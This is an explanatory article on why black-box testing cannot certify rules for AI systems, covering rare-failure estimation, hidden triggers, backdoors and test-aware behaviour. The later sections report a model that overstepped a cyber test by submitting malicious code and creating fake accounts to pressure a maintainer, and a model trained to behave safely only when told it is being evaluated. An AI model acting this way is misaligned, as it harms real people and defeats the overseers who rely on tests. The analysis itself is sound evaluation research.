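The tester's million queries reach only the third row. There is a 99 per cent chance that none of them contains the trigger, in which case the tester measures identical scores for both models and draws the same line. The forecast for the worst of ten billion queries is 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is right for A but about 18,000 times too low for B. Over ten billion uses, A would produce about 0.1 harmful answers on average and B about 90.

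This is the hidden-failure argument with scores in place of passes and failures. Scores don't help here, even though they carry more information, because B's scores on ordinary queries are unrelated to its behaviour on the trigger. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can predict unrelated behaviour on rare ones. By the rule of three, the tester would need about 300 million random queries to have a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger.

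Forecasts also fail on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic that users had sent to chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, about eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

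Their analysis separates several sources of error. Random noise in the top scores usually makes the forecast too high. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates. A curved tail can make the forecast too high or too low. If the test set lacks a rare kind of dangerous input, the forecast tends to be too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that represents later use, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and which included rare kinds of input that the small test sets usually lacked, this cut the squared error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. But the adjustment cannot account for a kind of input that is missing from all the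 training data, so the method does not directly protect against a trigger that nobody has thought of.

### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution q chosen to make failures more common than under the original distribution p. The tester then weights each input x by p(x)/q(x), as in the previous section, to correct for the change. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failing inputs divided by the number of samples.

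Suppose a model fails on one input in a billion, and sampling from q makes each failing input a million times as likely. About one sample in a thousand is then a failure, so 10,000 samples contain about ten. Each failure is given a weight of one millionth to correct for this oversampling, so the estimated failure rate is 10 × 10⁻⁶ / 10,000 = 10⁻⁹, which matches the true rate.

The method depends on q covering every important way of failing. If failures come from two equally common kinds of input and the search finds only one of them, the estimate will almost always be about half the true rate. The estimate is still right on average if q gives the missed inputs some probability, because one of them will occasionally be sampled with an enormous weight, but a tester who runs the procedure once will probably not see this happen.

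Wu and Hilton applied importance sampling to small transformers with one, two or four layers in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently from distributions based on, for example, English text or Python code. The rare event was a particular target token being the model's top choice for the next token. They chose targets for which this happened with probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling was unlikely to find even one example.

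They tried two kinds of search. One treated each position in the input separately and raised the probability of tokens that tended to push the model towards the target. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk through whole inputs, so it could also find tokens that mattered in combination. The first worked better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Calculating the weights in the formula requires only black-box access, because they depend on input distributions that the tester chose. But both searches used gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, and calculating these requires access to the model's parameters.

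Other researchers keep the query fixed and estimate how often the model's random choices lead to a bad answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from an altered version of the model that was more likely to fail, then reweighted them to match the original. For probabilities of around one in 10,000, their estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Some estimates were as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and the 10,000 ordinary answers collected per query were too few to check these. The method also needs the model's weights and a reliable judge of which answers are harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic judge can be wrong.

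Yang and colleagues tested rarer events, choosing ones whose probabilities they could calculate accurately in another way, such as a particular token appearing anywhere in the output. They studied more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For single-token events rarer than 10⁻⁷, their form of importance sampling was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the work of preparing the altered model. They warn that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". Similar weights usually suggest a reliable estimate, but they may be similar only because the sample contains just one way of failing.

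A newer method draws answers only from the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many answers in parallel, pausing periodically to copy promising partial answers and drop some of the others. They adjust how much each answer counts so that the estimate is right on average, however they choose which partial answers are promising. In practice they choose using the model's internal representations, so this method also goes beyond black-box testing. If none of the answers ends in a failure, the estimate is still zero.

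### Modelling the network's internal activity

Importance sampling fails if the search cannot find a failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns its input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output. But we can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random, which gives 2⁻²⁵⁶.

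Wu and Hilton therefore also tried fitting a distribution to a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Their main method of this kind, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), runs the model on n random inputs, records the activations just before the final step, and splits each set into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. Pairing every first part with every second part gives n² artificial sets of activations, and QLD estimates the probability of the target as the fraction of these sets that would make the model output it. With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to register events as rare as one in a billion without finding a real input that causes them.

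QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If large values of the two parts tend to occur together, or never occur together, the artificial combinations will give the wrong rate. In Wu and Hilton's comparison, QLD did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

That ranking depended partly on how they scored the methods. Their score was undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a tester with a new model doesn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and range of probabilities, but with a score that handles zeros without this adjustment. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned exactly zero, which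 would mean the event never happens. QLD avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events.

They also introduced a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It fits a distribution to the activations, draws samples from it, and keeps those that come closest to making the model choose the target. It then copies and varies these samples and repeats the selection until they make the model choose the target. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. For example, if the method keeps half the samples in each of 30 rounds, the estimate is (1/2)³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

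The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average than QLD's but more scattered. When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates much more, QLD did better because its estimates tended to be too high, so someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

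Even the true values in this experiment are uncertain. An event with probability 10⁻⁹ is expected to occur only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the estimate of its probability has a standard error of about 48 per cent. The fitted distribution may also be wrong in its tails, and some of the activations the method explores may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as "not a formal safety-certification method", and nobody has shown that it works on models as large as today's.

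### From an estimated rate to a rule

All these methods can support a claim that a failure rate is about r if the inputs follow a stated distribution and a stated regularity holds. The regularity might be a straight tail, a search that covers every important way of failing, or independence between two parts of the activations. A company can use such a claim to estimate how many failures to expect and decide whether that number is tolerable. Importance sampling can also find real failures, which refute the claim that the system always follows the rule if the tester can reproduce them on the original model.

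The failure rate may change greatly if the inputs change. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful queries without trying to trick the system. For one query, the estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700 in the worst of 25 rewordings. An attacker who can choose the wording will not sample it from the distribution the tester used.

A tester could try to avoid this problem by giving every possible input some probability, but the estimator would then have to distinguish extremely small failure rates from zero. The rule holds only if the failure rate is exactly zero, and if all 10¹⁰⁰ of the 20-token prompts counted earlier are equally likely, a single failing prompt gives a rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The rarest events with independently measured probabilities in these experiments had rates of about 10⁻⁹.

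The SHA-256 example shows that even a sensible estimate may not be enough to tell whether a failure exists. Suppose the inputs are 100 bits long and equally likely. Each input then has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the true probability of any chosen output is either zero or at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ is the correct average over all possible outputs, but no output has that probability, and the estimate does not show which outputs can occur.

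## When behaviour under test differs from behaviour in use

Even a perfect estimate of a system's failure rate on test inputs can be badly wrong once the inputs change. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test drives rarely include snow, while a customer in a snowy region drives in it on nearly every trip. If the car drives safely on clear roads but not in snow, snow is a trigger for failure, and the customer will see a much higher failure rate than the testers did.

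Let ε be the probability that a test input contains the trigger, and δ the probability that an input in use contains it. Suppose the trigger is snow. One test drive in 1,000 is snowy (ε = 0.001), but nine in ten of the customer's trips are (δ = 0.9). After 3,000 random test drives without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate. The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. A car that fails whenever it snows, and never otherwise, meets this bound but would fail on 90 per cent of the customer's trips.

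If the tester thinks to test the car in snow, about 300 snowy drives without a failure would be enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of such drives. It is harder to test for a trigger that the tester hasn't thought of.

### Random tests that miss the trigger

Srivastava finds a lower limit on the tester's error by comparing a safe system with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs except when the input contains the trigger. A judge gives each output a loss between 0 (harmless) and 1 (as bad as possible). The loss gap L is the unsafe system's average loss on inputs with the trigger minus its average loss on other inputs. A system's risk is its average loss over the inputs it receives in use. The unsafe system's risk is at least δL higher than the safe one's.

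Suppose a fair coin decides which system the tester gets. The tester runs m random tests and then estimates the risk in use.

1. Each test avoids the trigger with probability at least 1 − ε, so all m tests avoid it with probability at least (1 − ε)^m.
2. When they all avoid it, the two systems produce the same transcript, so the tester gives the same estimate for both.
3. Half the time, that estimate is on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two possible risks. The error is then at least half the gap, or δL/2.

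Multiplying these together, the average error is at least

(1 − ε)^m × ½ × δL/2 = (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

This is an average over the two systems, so the expected error is at least this large for one of them. The bound understates the tester's error because it counts none when the estimate is on the right side of the midpoint. The errors for the two systems always add up to at least δL, and counting both would double the bound.

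Suppose that the car makes a dangerous mistake on half its snowy trips and on no others. Then L is 0.5, and the customer's true risk is 45 per cent.

| Random test drives | Chance that none is snowy | Average error is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10.2 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 37% | 4.1 percentage points |
| 2,996 | 5% | 0.56 percentage points |
| 4,606 | 1% | 0.11 percentage points |

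With ε = 0.001, the tester needs 1,000 drives on average to encounter snow, and about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of encountering it at least once.

Even a tester who encounters the trigger may not be able to estimate the risk. In the proof, the tester knows the two possible risks in advance. But a real tester who sees the car fail in snow still has to find out how often each customer will drive in snow, and the test drives don't provide that information.

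### Testers who choose their own inputs

A tester who can choose the conditions can simply drive in winter. To find a limit that also covers adaptive testers, Srivastava considers a trigger that nobody can guess. The proof picks the set of triggering inputs at random, giving each input probability ε of being in it. As in the hidden-failure argument, m adaptive queries all miss the set with probability at least 1 − mε, and the transcript is then the same as the safe system's. The rest of the argument works as before, with a smaller gap between the two risks, and the error is at least

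(εL/4)(1 − mε).

By Yao's principle, this also applies to testers who make random choices.

The bound contains ε instead of δ because the choice of triggering inputs in the proof does not depend on which inputs are common in use. On average, a fraction ε of the inputs in use are therefore triggers too, and the unsafe system's risk is only εL higher. With ε = 0.001, L = 1 and 100 queries, the bound is about 0.02 percentage points. A tester who reports zero risk would be wrong by about 0.1 percentage points on average. That error might be tolerable when estimating average harm, but not when certifying that a system always follows a rule.

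The printed proof omits the condition that the tested inputs must make up only a small share of those the system receives in use. If the system received only one input in use, a single query could reveal its risk exactly.

An adaptive tester can make an error as large as the one in the snow example only if inputs in use contain the trigger much more often than the tester's queries do, whatever the tester tries. Srivastava says this requires privileged information, such as a secret key that someone uses when the system is in operation. But an ordinary fact the tester doesn't know, such as a habit most future users share, could have the same effect.

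### Triggers protected by a secret

Cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Srivastava proves that, if such functions exist, a black-box tester can be unable to tell a safe system from an unsafe one, even when every input in use contains the trigger (δ = 1).

The theorem covers efficient testers, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than some power of the key's length. Without the key, such a tester can identify the system only slightly more often than by tossing a coin. As the key gets longer, this advantage shrinks faster than one divided by any power of the key's length.

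Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) had already proved a related result about classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They describe a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a sample of applications, but a dishonest company could keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly. If secure digital signatures exist, no efficient tester without the key can find an input on which the tampered model differs from the original, even by querying both.

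An undetectable backdoor would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify that small changes to an input never change a classifier's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a training method that always produces classifiers with this property. If someone could plant such a backdoor in that method, the resulting classifier would break the rule near every input, yet no efficient tester could distinguish it from one that never breaks the rule. For two simple learning methods, they prove that even an inspector with the weights and the training data could not detect the tampering, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

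These theorems rest on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, and they don't apply to a tester with unlimited time, who could try every input. Srivastava's theorem also requires that the tester has no separate way to compute the function the system uses, because such a tester would easily find the trigger. In both papers, someone has to build the unsafe system on purpose and keep the key secret.

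*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that data poisoning, a common kind of attack, cannot achieve this level of protection. The attacker corrupts some of the training examples so that the model learns to misbehave on certain inputs. The attack works only if the training process can learn the trigger from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can therefore run the same process and obtain a program that recognises the trigger. If a trigger is too hard for the defender to learn in this way, it is also too hard for the model. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this result.

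A tester who has never seen a failure has no labelled examples of the trigger, so cannot use Kaneko's result to find it. But the result does suggest that a trigger a model learned from labels alone will be easier to reconstruct than a cryptographic one.

### When the test itself affects behaviour

Signs that a test is taking place can also affect a system's behaviour. A language model might behave safely when its prompt resembles a benchmark question and unsafely otherwise. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It only requires the model's behaviour to depend on some feature that is more common in tests than in use, and need not involve anything like human awareness.

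Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether a tester can identify the rule such a system follows. As in the quus argument, the tester observes only finitely many situations, and two hypotheses about the system agree on all of them but disagree elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro adds the premise that the system's behaviour can depend on a signal correlated with testing.

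Under both hypotheses, the system responds in the same way to every input and signal that occurs in testing. Each possible transcript is therefore equally likely under both, so no method of scoring the transcript can distinguish the hypotheses. More tests of the same kind may not help, since they all contain the same signal.

More encouragingly, Santos-Grueiro also shows that the probability of any action can differ between testing and use by at most √(2I). Here I is the mutual information, in nats, between what the system observes and whether it is being tested. It is zero if the observations give no clue about whether a test is taking place.

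For example, if the system's only clue to whether it is being tested is a yes-or-no signal that is right 55 per cent of the time, and tests and real use are equally common, then I is about 0.005, and the probability of a harmful action can differ between tests and use by at most 10 percentage points. If the signal is right 75 per cent of the time, the limit is about 51 points. Making tests more realistic therefore limits how much behaviour can change. But the system also observes the inputs themselves, so a test without snow still differs from a winter drive. Even if tests and use are indistinguishable, the tester still has only a finite sample.

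Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem using simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. Visible guardrails always surrounded the bridge in the test layouts, but were present only half the time in the layouts that represented use. One agent avoided the lava regardless, while another took risky shortcuts when there were few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent, so the second looked just as safe. In use, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent.

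### The experiment with Llama-3.2-3B

Santos-Grueiro then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to behave differently under test. It learned to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced real use. These labels stood in for behaviour, so the model never had to produce anything harmful. On new requests with the same two announcements, it chose the intended label every time. A tester who used only the evaluation announcement would have seen only "refuse" labels.

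The model did much worse when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements. Across 2,880 reworded cases, it gave the intended label only 15.9 per cent of the time:

| Meaning of the reworded announcement | "Refuse" | "Comply" | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Real use | 501 | 1 | 938 |

All but one of the 960 labels the model gave were refusals, so it had learned to respond to particular wording rather than to the general idea of being tested. Santos-Grueiro reports a gap of about 84 percentage points between the original and reworded evaluation announcements. But that calculation uses a 15.9 per cent rate of intended labels, which also covers announcements of real use. For reworded evaluation announcements alone, the rate was 32 per cent, so the gap is about 68 points.

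The experiment shows that a language model can pass every test of one kind while following a different rule elsewhere. It doesn't show that models learn to do this by themselves, because Santos-Grueiro trained this one to do it. The reworded announcements also suggest that varying the wording of a test may expose behaviour that depends on exact phrases, though this could miss a model that recognises tests in a more general way.

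### Evidence from leading models

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the tests ran with open internet access and some safety filters off. One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

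In its written reasoning, the model often described its targets as part of the simulation. If that belief explained its attacks, it might have left people alone when it knew they were real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for UK AISI by recreating the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 again often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

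A model's output can therefore describe a situation as a test without the model's behaviour depending on that description. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

In September 2026, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about other incidents. Its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that a contractor had accidentally connected to the internet. In July, the company had said that the models seemed to have done this because they believed the targets were simulated. It later decided that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

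Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of one incident, after editing the evidence about whether the environment was real. Stronger signs that it was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. The model stopped only when it was clear that the environment was real and not a test.

The results for newer models are harder to interpret. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. But the newer models took such an action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic warns that the results may not carry over to the real world. UK AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less often and said more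 often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

A model's awareness that it is being tested could make the measured attack rate too low or too high. A model that holds back because it recognises a test will attack more often in real use than the test suggests, while one that attacks because it thinks nobody real can get hurt will attack less often. The lower rate is compatible with both explanations.

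### Does ordinary training produce this behaviour?

One objection to the hidden-failure argument is that nobody chooses a trained model to defeat a tester. This objection applies to these theoretical results too. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds describe worst-case models and don't imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. The cryptographic backdoors require a dishonest builder, and Santos-Grueiro's Llama model was trained to switch behaviour.

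Santos-Grueiro distinguishes incidental dependence, in which a system works poorly in conditions unlike its tests, from strategic dependence, in which it behaves differently in tests because that serves some objective. Incidental dependence needs no special explanation. A self-driving car can drive badly in snow simply because it has had little training there, and the language models that failed at long sums could do so without recognising a test. The objection is therefore much stronger against claims that ordinary training often produces strategic dependence than against claims about incidental dependence.

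To show that ordinary training leads models to behave better under test, researchers would need to study models that nobody had deliberately trained to switch behaviour. They would have to change only the signs of testing and find that the models reliably behaved better when those signs were present. They would also need to show that the difference served an objective and wasn't a side effect of unfamiliar wording. Repeating the experiment on many models would give an estimate of how often training produces such behaviour.

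It is hard to tell whether a model behaves differently under test, mainly because the supposedly real condition is usually another test. If the model behaves the same in both conditions, testing may not affect its behaviour, or the model may have detected that both were tests. Comparing tests with records of real use avoids this problem, but then the tasks may differ as well.

The experiments on Mythos 5 come fairly close to the right design, since Anthropic changed only the evidence about whether the situation was real. The model's behaviour depended somewhat on this evidence, but it behaved worse when it could still regard the situation as a simulation, which is the opposite of passing tests and then misbehaving in use. The 80 and 30 per cent figures measure how often the models took harmful actions in a scenario designed to reproduce one incident, not how often training produces a model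 that behaves well only in tests.

Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for unauthorised access to real systems and found no cases of similar severity beyond the four incidents it already knew about. This is some evidence that such incidents were rare in its testing and training, but most of those transcripts did not put a model in the same situation.

Anthropic's tests before release had not indicated behaviour this severe. Anthropic says it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. This omission is closer to the example of the car tested without snow than to that of a trigger protected by a secret key. The company has since added such an exercise, but thinks its tests probably have other gaps.

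## Assumptions under which finite tests are enough

The impossibility results so far assume a model class that contains both a flawless system and near-copies that fail on untested inputs. A tester with good reason to rule out the near-copies may be able to certify the system with very few tests. Wu and colleagues, whose small-circuit theorem showed how a block of failures can stay hidden, therefore recommend stating the assumptions behind any guarantee.

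### Parity functions

A parity function uses a fixed set of its input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1s, and 0 otherwise. There are 2^n parity functions on n-bit inputs, one for each possible set of bits.

Suppose a tester knows that a box computes a parity function and wants to check that it is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 5. If the box instead computes the parity of bits 1, 2 and 7, it is wrong whenever bits 5 and 7 differ, which happens on half of all inputs. Any other wrong parity function also errs on exactly half, because at least one bit affects either its output or the correct function's, but not both. Flipping that bit changes whether the two outputs agree, so the functions disagree on exactly one input in each pair that differs only in that bit.

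A random query therefore has a 1/2 chance of exposing a wrong parity function. The probability that 20 independent random queries all fail to expose it is 1/2^20, or about one in a million, regardless of input length. Since this holds for every system in the class, 20 passes are a certificate in the sense defined at the start.

With n chosen queries, there is no chance of error. Each query contains a single 1, in a different position each time, and the answer is 1 exactly when the function depends on that position, so the n answers reveal the whole function. The computer scientist Angluin calls this exact identification, meaning the method always stops and makes a single guess, which must be exactly right. Fewer than n queries are not always enough, because n − 1 yes-or-no answers can form only 2^(n−1) patterns, and there are 2^n functions to tell apart.

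If a circuit with 40-bit inputs is known to compute a parity function, 40 queries are enough to determine which one. If the circuit could instead be either flawless or wrong on exactly one input, the tester needs about half a trillion queries to tell whether it is flawless, even with a one-in-three chance of error. Both classes have about a trillion members, but any two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs, while the flawless circuit disagrees with each faulty one on only one input.

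The certificate is valid only if the assumption is true. If a fault makes the box give a wrong answer on just one input, and that input contains several 1s, the box no longer computes a parity function. It will still pass all 40 chosen queries and almost certainly 20 random ones.

### Polynomials

A polynomial of degree at most d is a sum of powers of x, up to x^d, each multiplied by a constant. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than d points, because their difference is also a polynomial of degree at most d, with at most d zeros. If a tester knows that a box computes such a polynomial, correct answers at d + 1 different points prove that it computes the right one.

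In an earlier example, f(x) = x and x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) gave the same outputs at 4, 8 and 11, using remainders after division by 19. The second function has degree 3, so a tester who knows that the degree is at most 2 can exclude it after those three tests. A tester who knows only that the degree is at most 3 needs a fourth test, at any other input. Each further increase of 1 in the limit requires one more test. In this arithmetic, every function from the numbers 0 to 18 to themselves is a polynomial of degree at most 18, so a limit of 18 excludes no function, and the tester has to try all 19 inputs.

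The same method works for addition. Suppose a tester knows that a box's answer to the pair (a, b) is always a constant plus a fixed multiple of a plus a fixed multiple of b. Correct answers to 0 + 0, 1 + 0 and 0 + 1 then prove that it adds every pair correctly. Quus does not have this form, so the tester can rule out the sceptic's hypothesis before making any queries.

When a polynomial has many variables, random testing requires fewer tests. If a tester picks each variable's value independently and uniformly from q values, two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree on at most a fraction d/q of the possible inputs (the Schwartz–Zippel lemma). With degree 3 and 1,000 values for each variable, a wrong polynomial passes one random test with probability at most 0.3 per cent and two independent tests with probability at most nine in a million. These bounds hold for any number of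 variables.

### Machines with a limited number of states

Many devices have memory, so their response to an input depends on what came before. A finite-state machine has a fixed set of internal states, and its current state and the input determine its output and next state. In 1956, the American mathematician Edward Moore proved that the results of any finite experiment on such a machine also fit some other machine that behaves differently later. He also proved that a known limit on the number of states can remove this difficulty.

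*Testing Software Design* (Chow, 1978) turned this idea into a practical method. The tester has a design with n states and assumes that the device has at most m. Each test brings the device to one of the design's states, enters an input followed by up to m − n arbitrary further inputs, and ends with a sequence chosen to tell the design's states apart. A device that passes all the tests behaves as the design requires on every sequence of inputs, however long. Chow applied the method by hand to three computer graphics systems, but only to the parts of their control logic that finite-state machines could represent.

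Allowing for extra states requires more testing, as a lock with a ten-digit keypad shows. Suppose someone has disabled the lock, so it should never open. The design needs only one state, but the tester worries that the manufacturer left in a master code. A device with m states can hide an m-digit code by using its states to count the correct digits received so far.

It is enough to try every m-digit code, resetting the device before each one. During the shortest sequence that opens the lock, the device must be in a different state before each digit, because if it returned to an earlier state, the digits in between would be unnecessary. The sequence therefore has at most m digits. The tester can't do much better, since each key press completes at most one m-digit code and there are 10^m codes.

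At a billion codes a second, ruling out a master code takes about 17 minutes if the device has at most 12 states and about 3,200 years if it has at most 20. Five bits of memory are enough for 20 states. Peleska (2008) points out that hardware limits make every real system a finite-state machine, but one with far too many states to test this way in practice.

Tests can be much shorter if the device has no more states than the design. If the device also has a reliable reset, Yannakakis (2006) gives a total test length proportional to d × n³, where d is the number of possible inputs. *Conformance Testing* describes the same trade-off between assumptions and test length across a range of methods. Some are efficient only under very strong assumptions, while others allow for more kinds of device but need exponentially long tests.

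The same tests can sometimes prove more under a better assumption. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager, 2024) replaces the limit on the total number of states with a limit on how many inputs it takes to reach any state from a set of known starting points. For instance, trying all four-digit codes on the keypad covers every device that can reach each of its states within three presses after a reset. Such a device can have up to 1,111 states, whereas the older assumption allowed only four. The paper proves that two established test-generation methods already give this stronger guarantee and that three others do not always.

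### Smooth functions

Engineers often assume that similar inputs produce similar outputs. If a system has Lipschitz constant K, the outputs for two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most K × r.

Suppose a system takes d numbers between 0 and 1 and returns a safety score, and the rule is that the score never falls below 0. The distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any one of the d numbers. Suppose also that the scores of two inputs never differ by more than 10 times the distance between them. If a test gives a score of 0.5, the score cannot fall below 0 anywhere within 0.05 of the tested input, so one test covers a cube with sides of 0.1. If the tests are evenly spaced and each gives a score of at least 0.5, ten are enough when d is 1, a hundred when d is 2, and 10^d in general.

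If the score is 0.5 everywhere, no arrangement of fewer than 10^d tests is enough, where d is the number of inputs. Each test covers only 1/10^d of the volume of the input space, so fewer tests would leave a gap, and another function with the same Lipschitz constant could match all the results and fall below 0 inside it. A system with six inputs needs a million tests. A system that takes a small black-and-white photograph of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and needs 10^784 tests.

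Scovel and Steinwart (2018), in *Hypothesis Testing for Validation and Certification*, avoid this growth by certifying that failure is improbable instead of that the rule always holds. They assume that the inputs vary independently and that the tester knows how far each one alone can move the score. Suppose there are 100 inputs and each can move the score by at most 0.1. The inequality they use implies that a score 3 or more below the average has a probability of at most e^(−18), or about one in 66 million. If 1,000 random tests have an average score of 3.05, the tester can be 99 per cent confident that scores below 0, which break the rule, are at least that rare. Without these assumptions, 1,000 passes would show, with the same confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.46 per cent. But the 100 inputs together could move the score by as much as 10, so some combinations of inputs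 may still break the rule.

### Property testing

A tester who accepts a weaker conclusion can sometimes avoid assuming anything about the model class. In property testing, the tester must distinguish systems that have a property from systems that are far from having it, and may give either verdict about the rest. A system is ε-far from a property if its answers on at least a fraction ε of all inputs would have to change for it to have the property.

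The standard example is the linearity test that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced in 1990, as part of a method for making mostly correct programs correct their own errors. For functions that turn n bits into one, it tests whether the function is a parity function:

1. Choose two random inputs, x and y.
2. Form a third input, x ⊕ y, which has a 1 wherever exactly one of x and y has a 1.
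3. Query all three, and pass the box if f(x) ⊕ f(y) = f(x ⊕ y).

A parity function always passes. Later work showed that any function ε-far from every parity function fails each round with probability at least ε. If ε is 1 per cent, 299 rounds of three queries each (897 queries) without a failure are enough to exclude such functions with 95 per cent confidence. The number is the same for 40-bit and 4,000-bit inputs, and the test requires no assumptions about how the box works.

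The test also doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it compares the box's answers with one another. Similarly, a tester can check a function that should multiply by a fixed number by seeing whether f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b). Such checks are useful when nobody has an independent way to compute the right answers. The lack of an independent way was one reason so few users noticed the Pentium's errors.

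A box with 40-bit inputs can be within 1 per cent of a parity function and still give about 11 billion wrong answers. If it is wrong on just one input, the chance that 299 rounds include that input is less than one in a billion. Property testing can therefore replace an assumption about the system when the tester needs a low error rate on random inputs, but not when the rule must hold everywhere.

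### Certifying robustness with a tolerance

A classifier is robust at an input if no small change to that input changes the label it assigns. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) ask in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* when a tester who can only query a classifier can estimate how often it is both correct and robust on inputs from a given distribution. Randomly sampling inputs lets the tester estimate an average over the distribution, but it doesn't establish that every small change to a sampled input leaves the label the same.

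Suppose inputs are points in a plane and the tester knows the classifier divides the plane with a straight line. If the permitted changes to a point form a diamond around it, the tester can query the point and the diamond's four corners. If all five labels match, the whole diamond lies on one side of the line. If they differ, the tester has found a permitted change that alters the label.

If the permitted changes form a circle, no finite number of queries is always enough, because the line where the label changes can cut off a thin sliver between two of the points tested. Ashtiani and colleagues therefore introduce tolerant certification, in which the tester may count a point as vulnerable if the label changes within a slightly larger circle. The tester can then query the corners of a polygon that fits between the two circles. A tolerance of 1 per cent of the radius requires 23 corners, and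 a tolerance of 0.01 per cent requires 223.

Ashtiani and colleagues call a set of queries a witness set if the answers settle, for every classifier in the class, whether a point is vulnerable. Whether a small witness set exists depends on the permitted changes as well as the class. If a classifier divides a d-dimensional space with a flat boundary, the diamond has 2d corners to test. A cube has 2^d, and the boundary could cut off any one of them, so all of them need testing. Tests on pictures often use the cube because it allows every pixel to change by up to some small amount.

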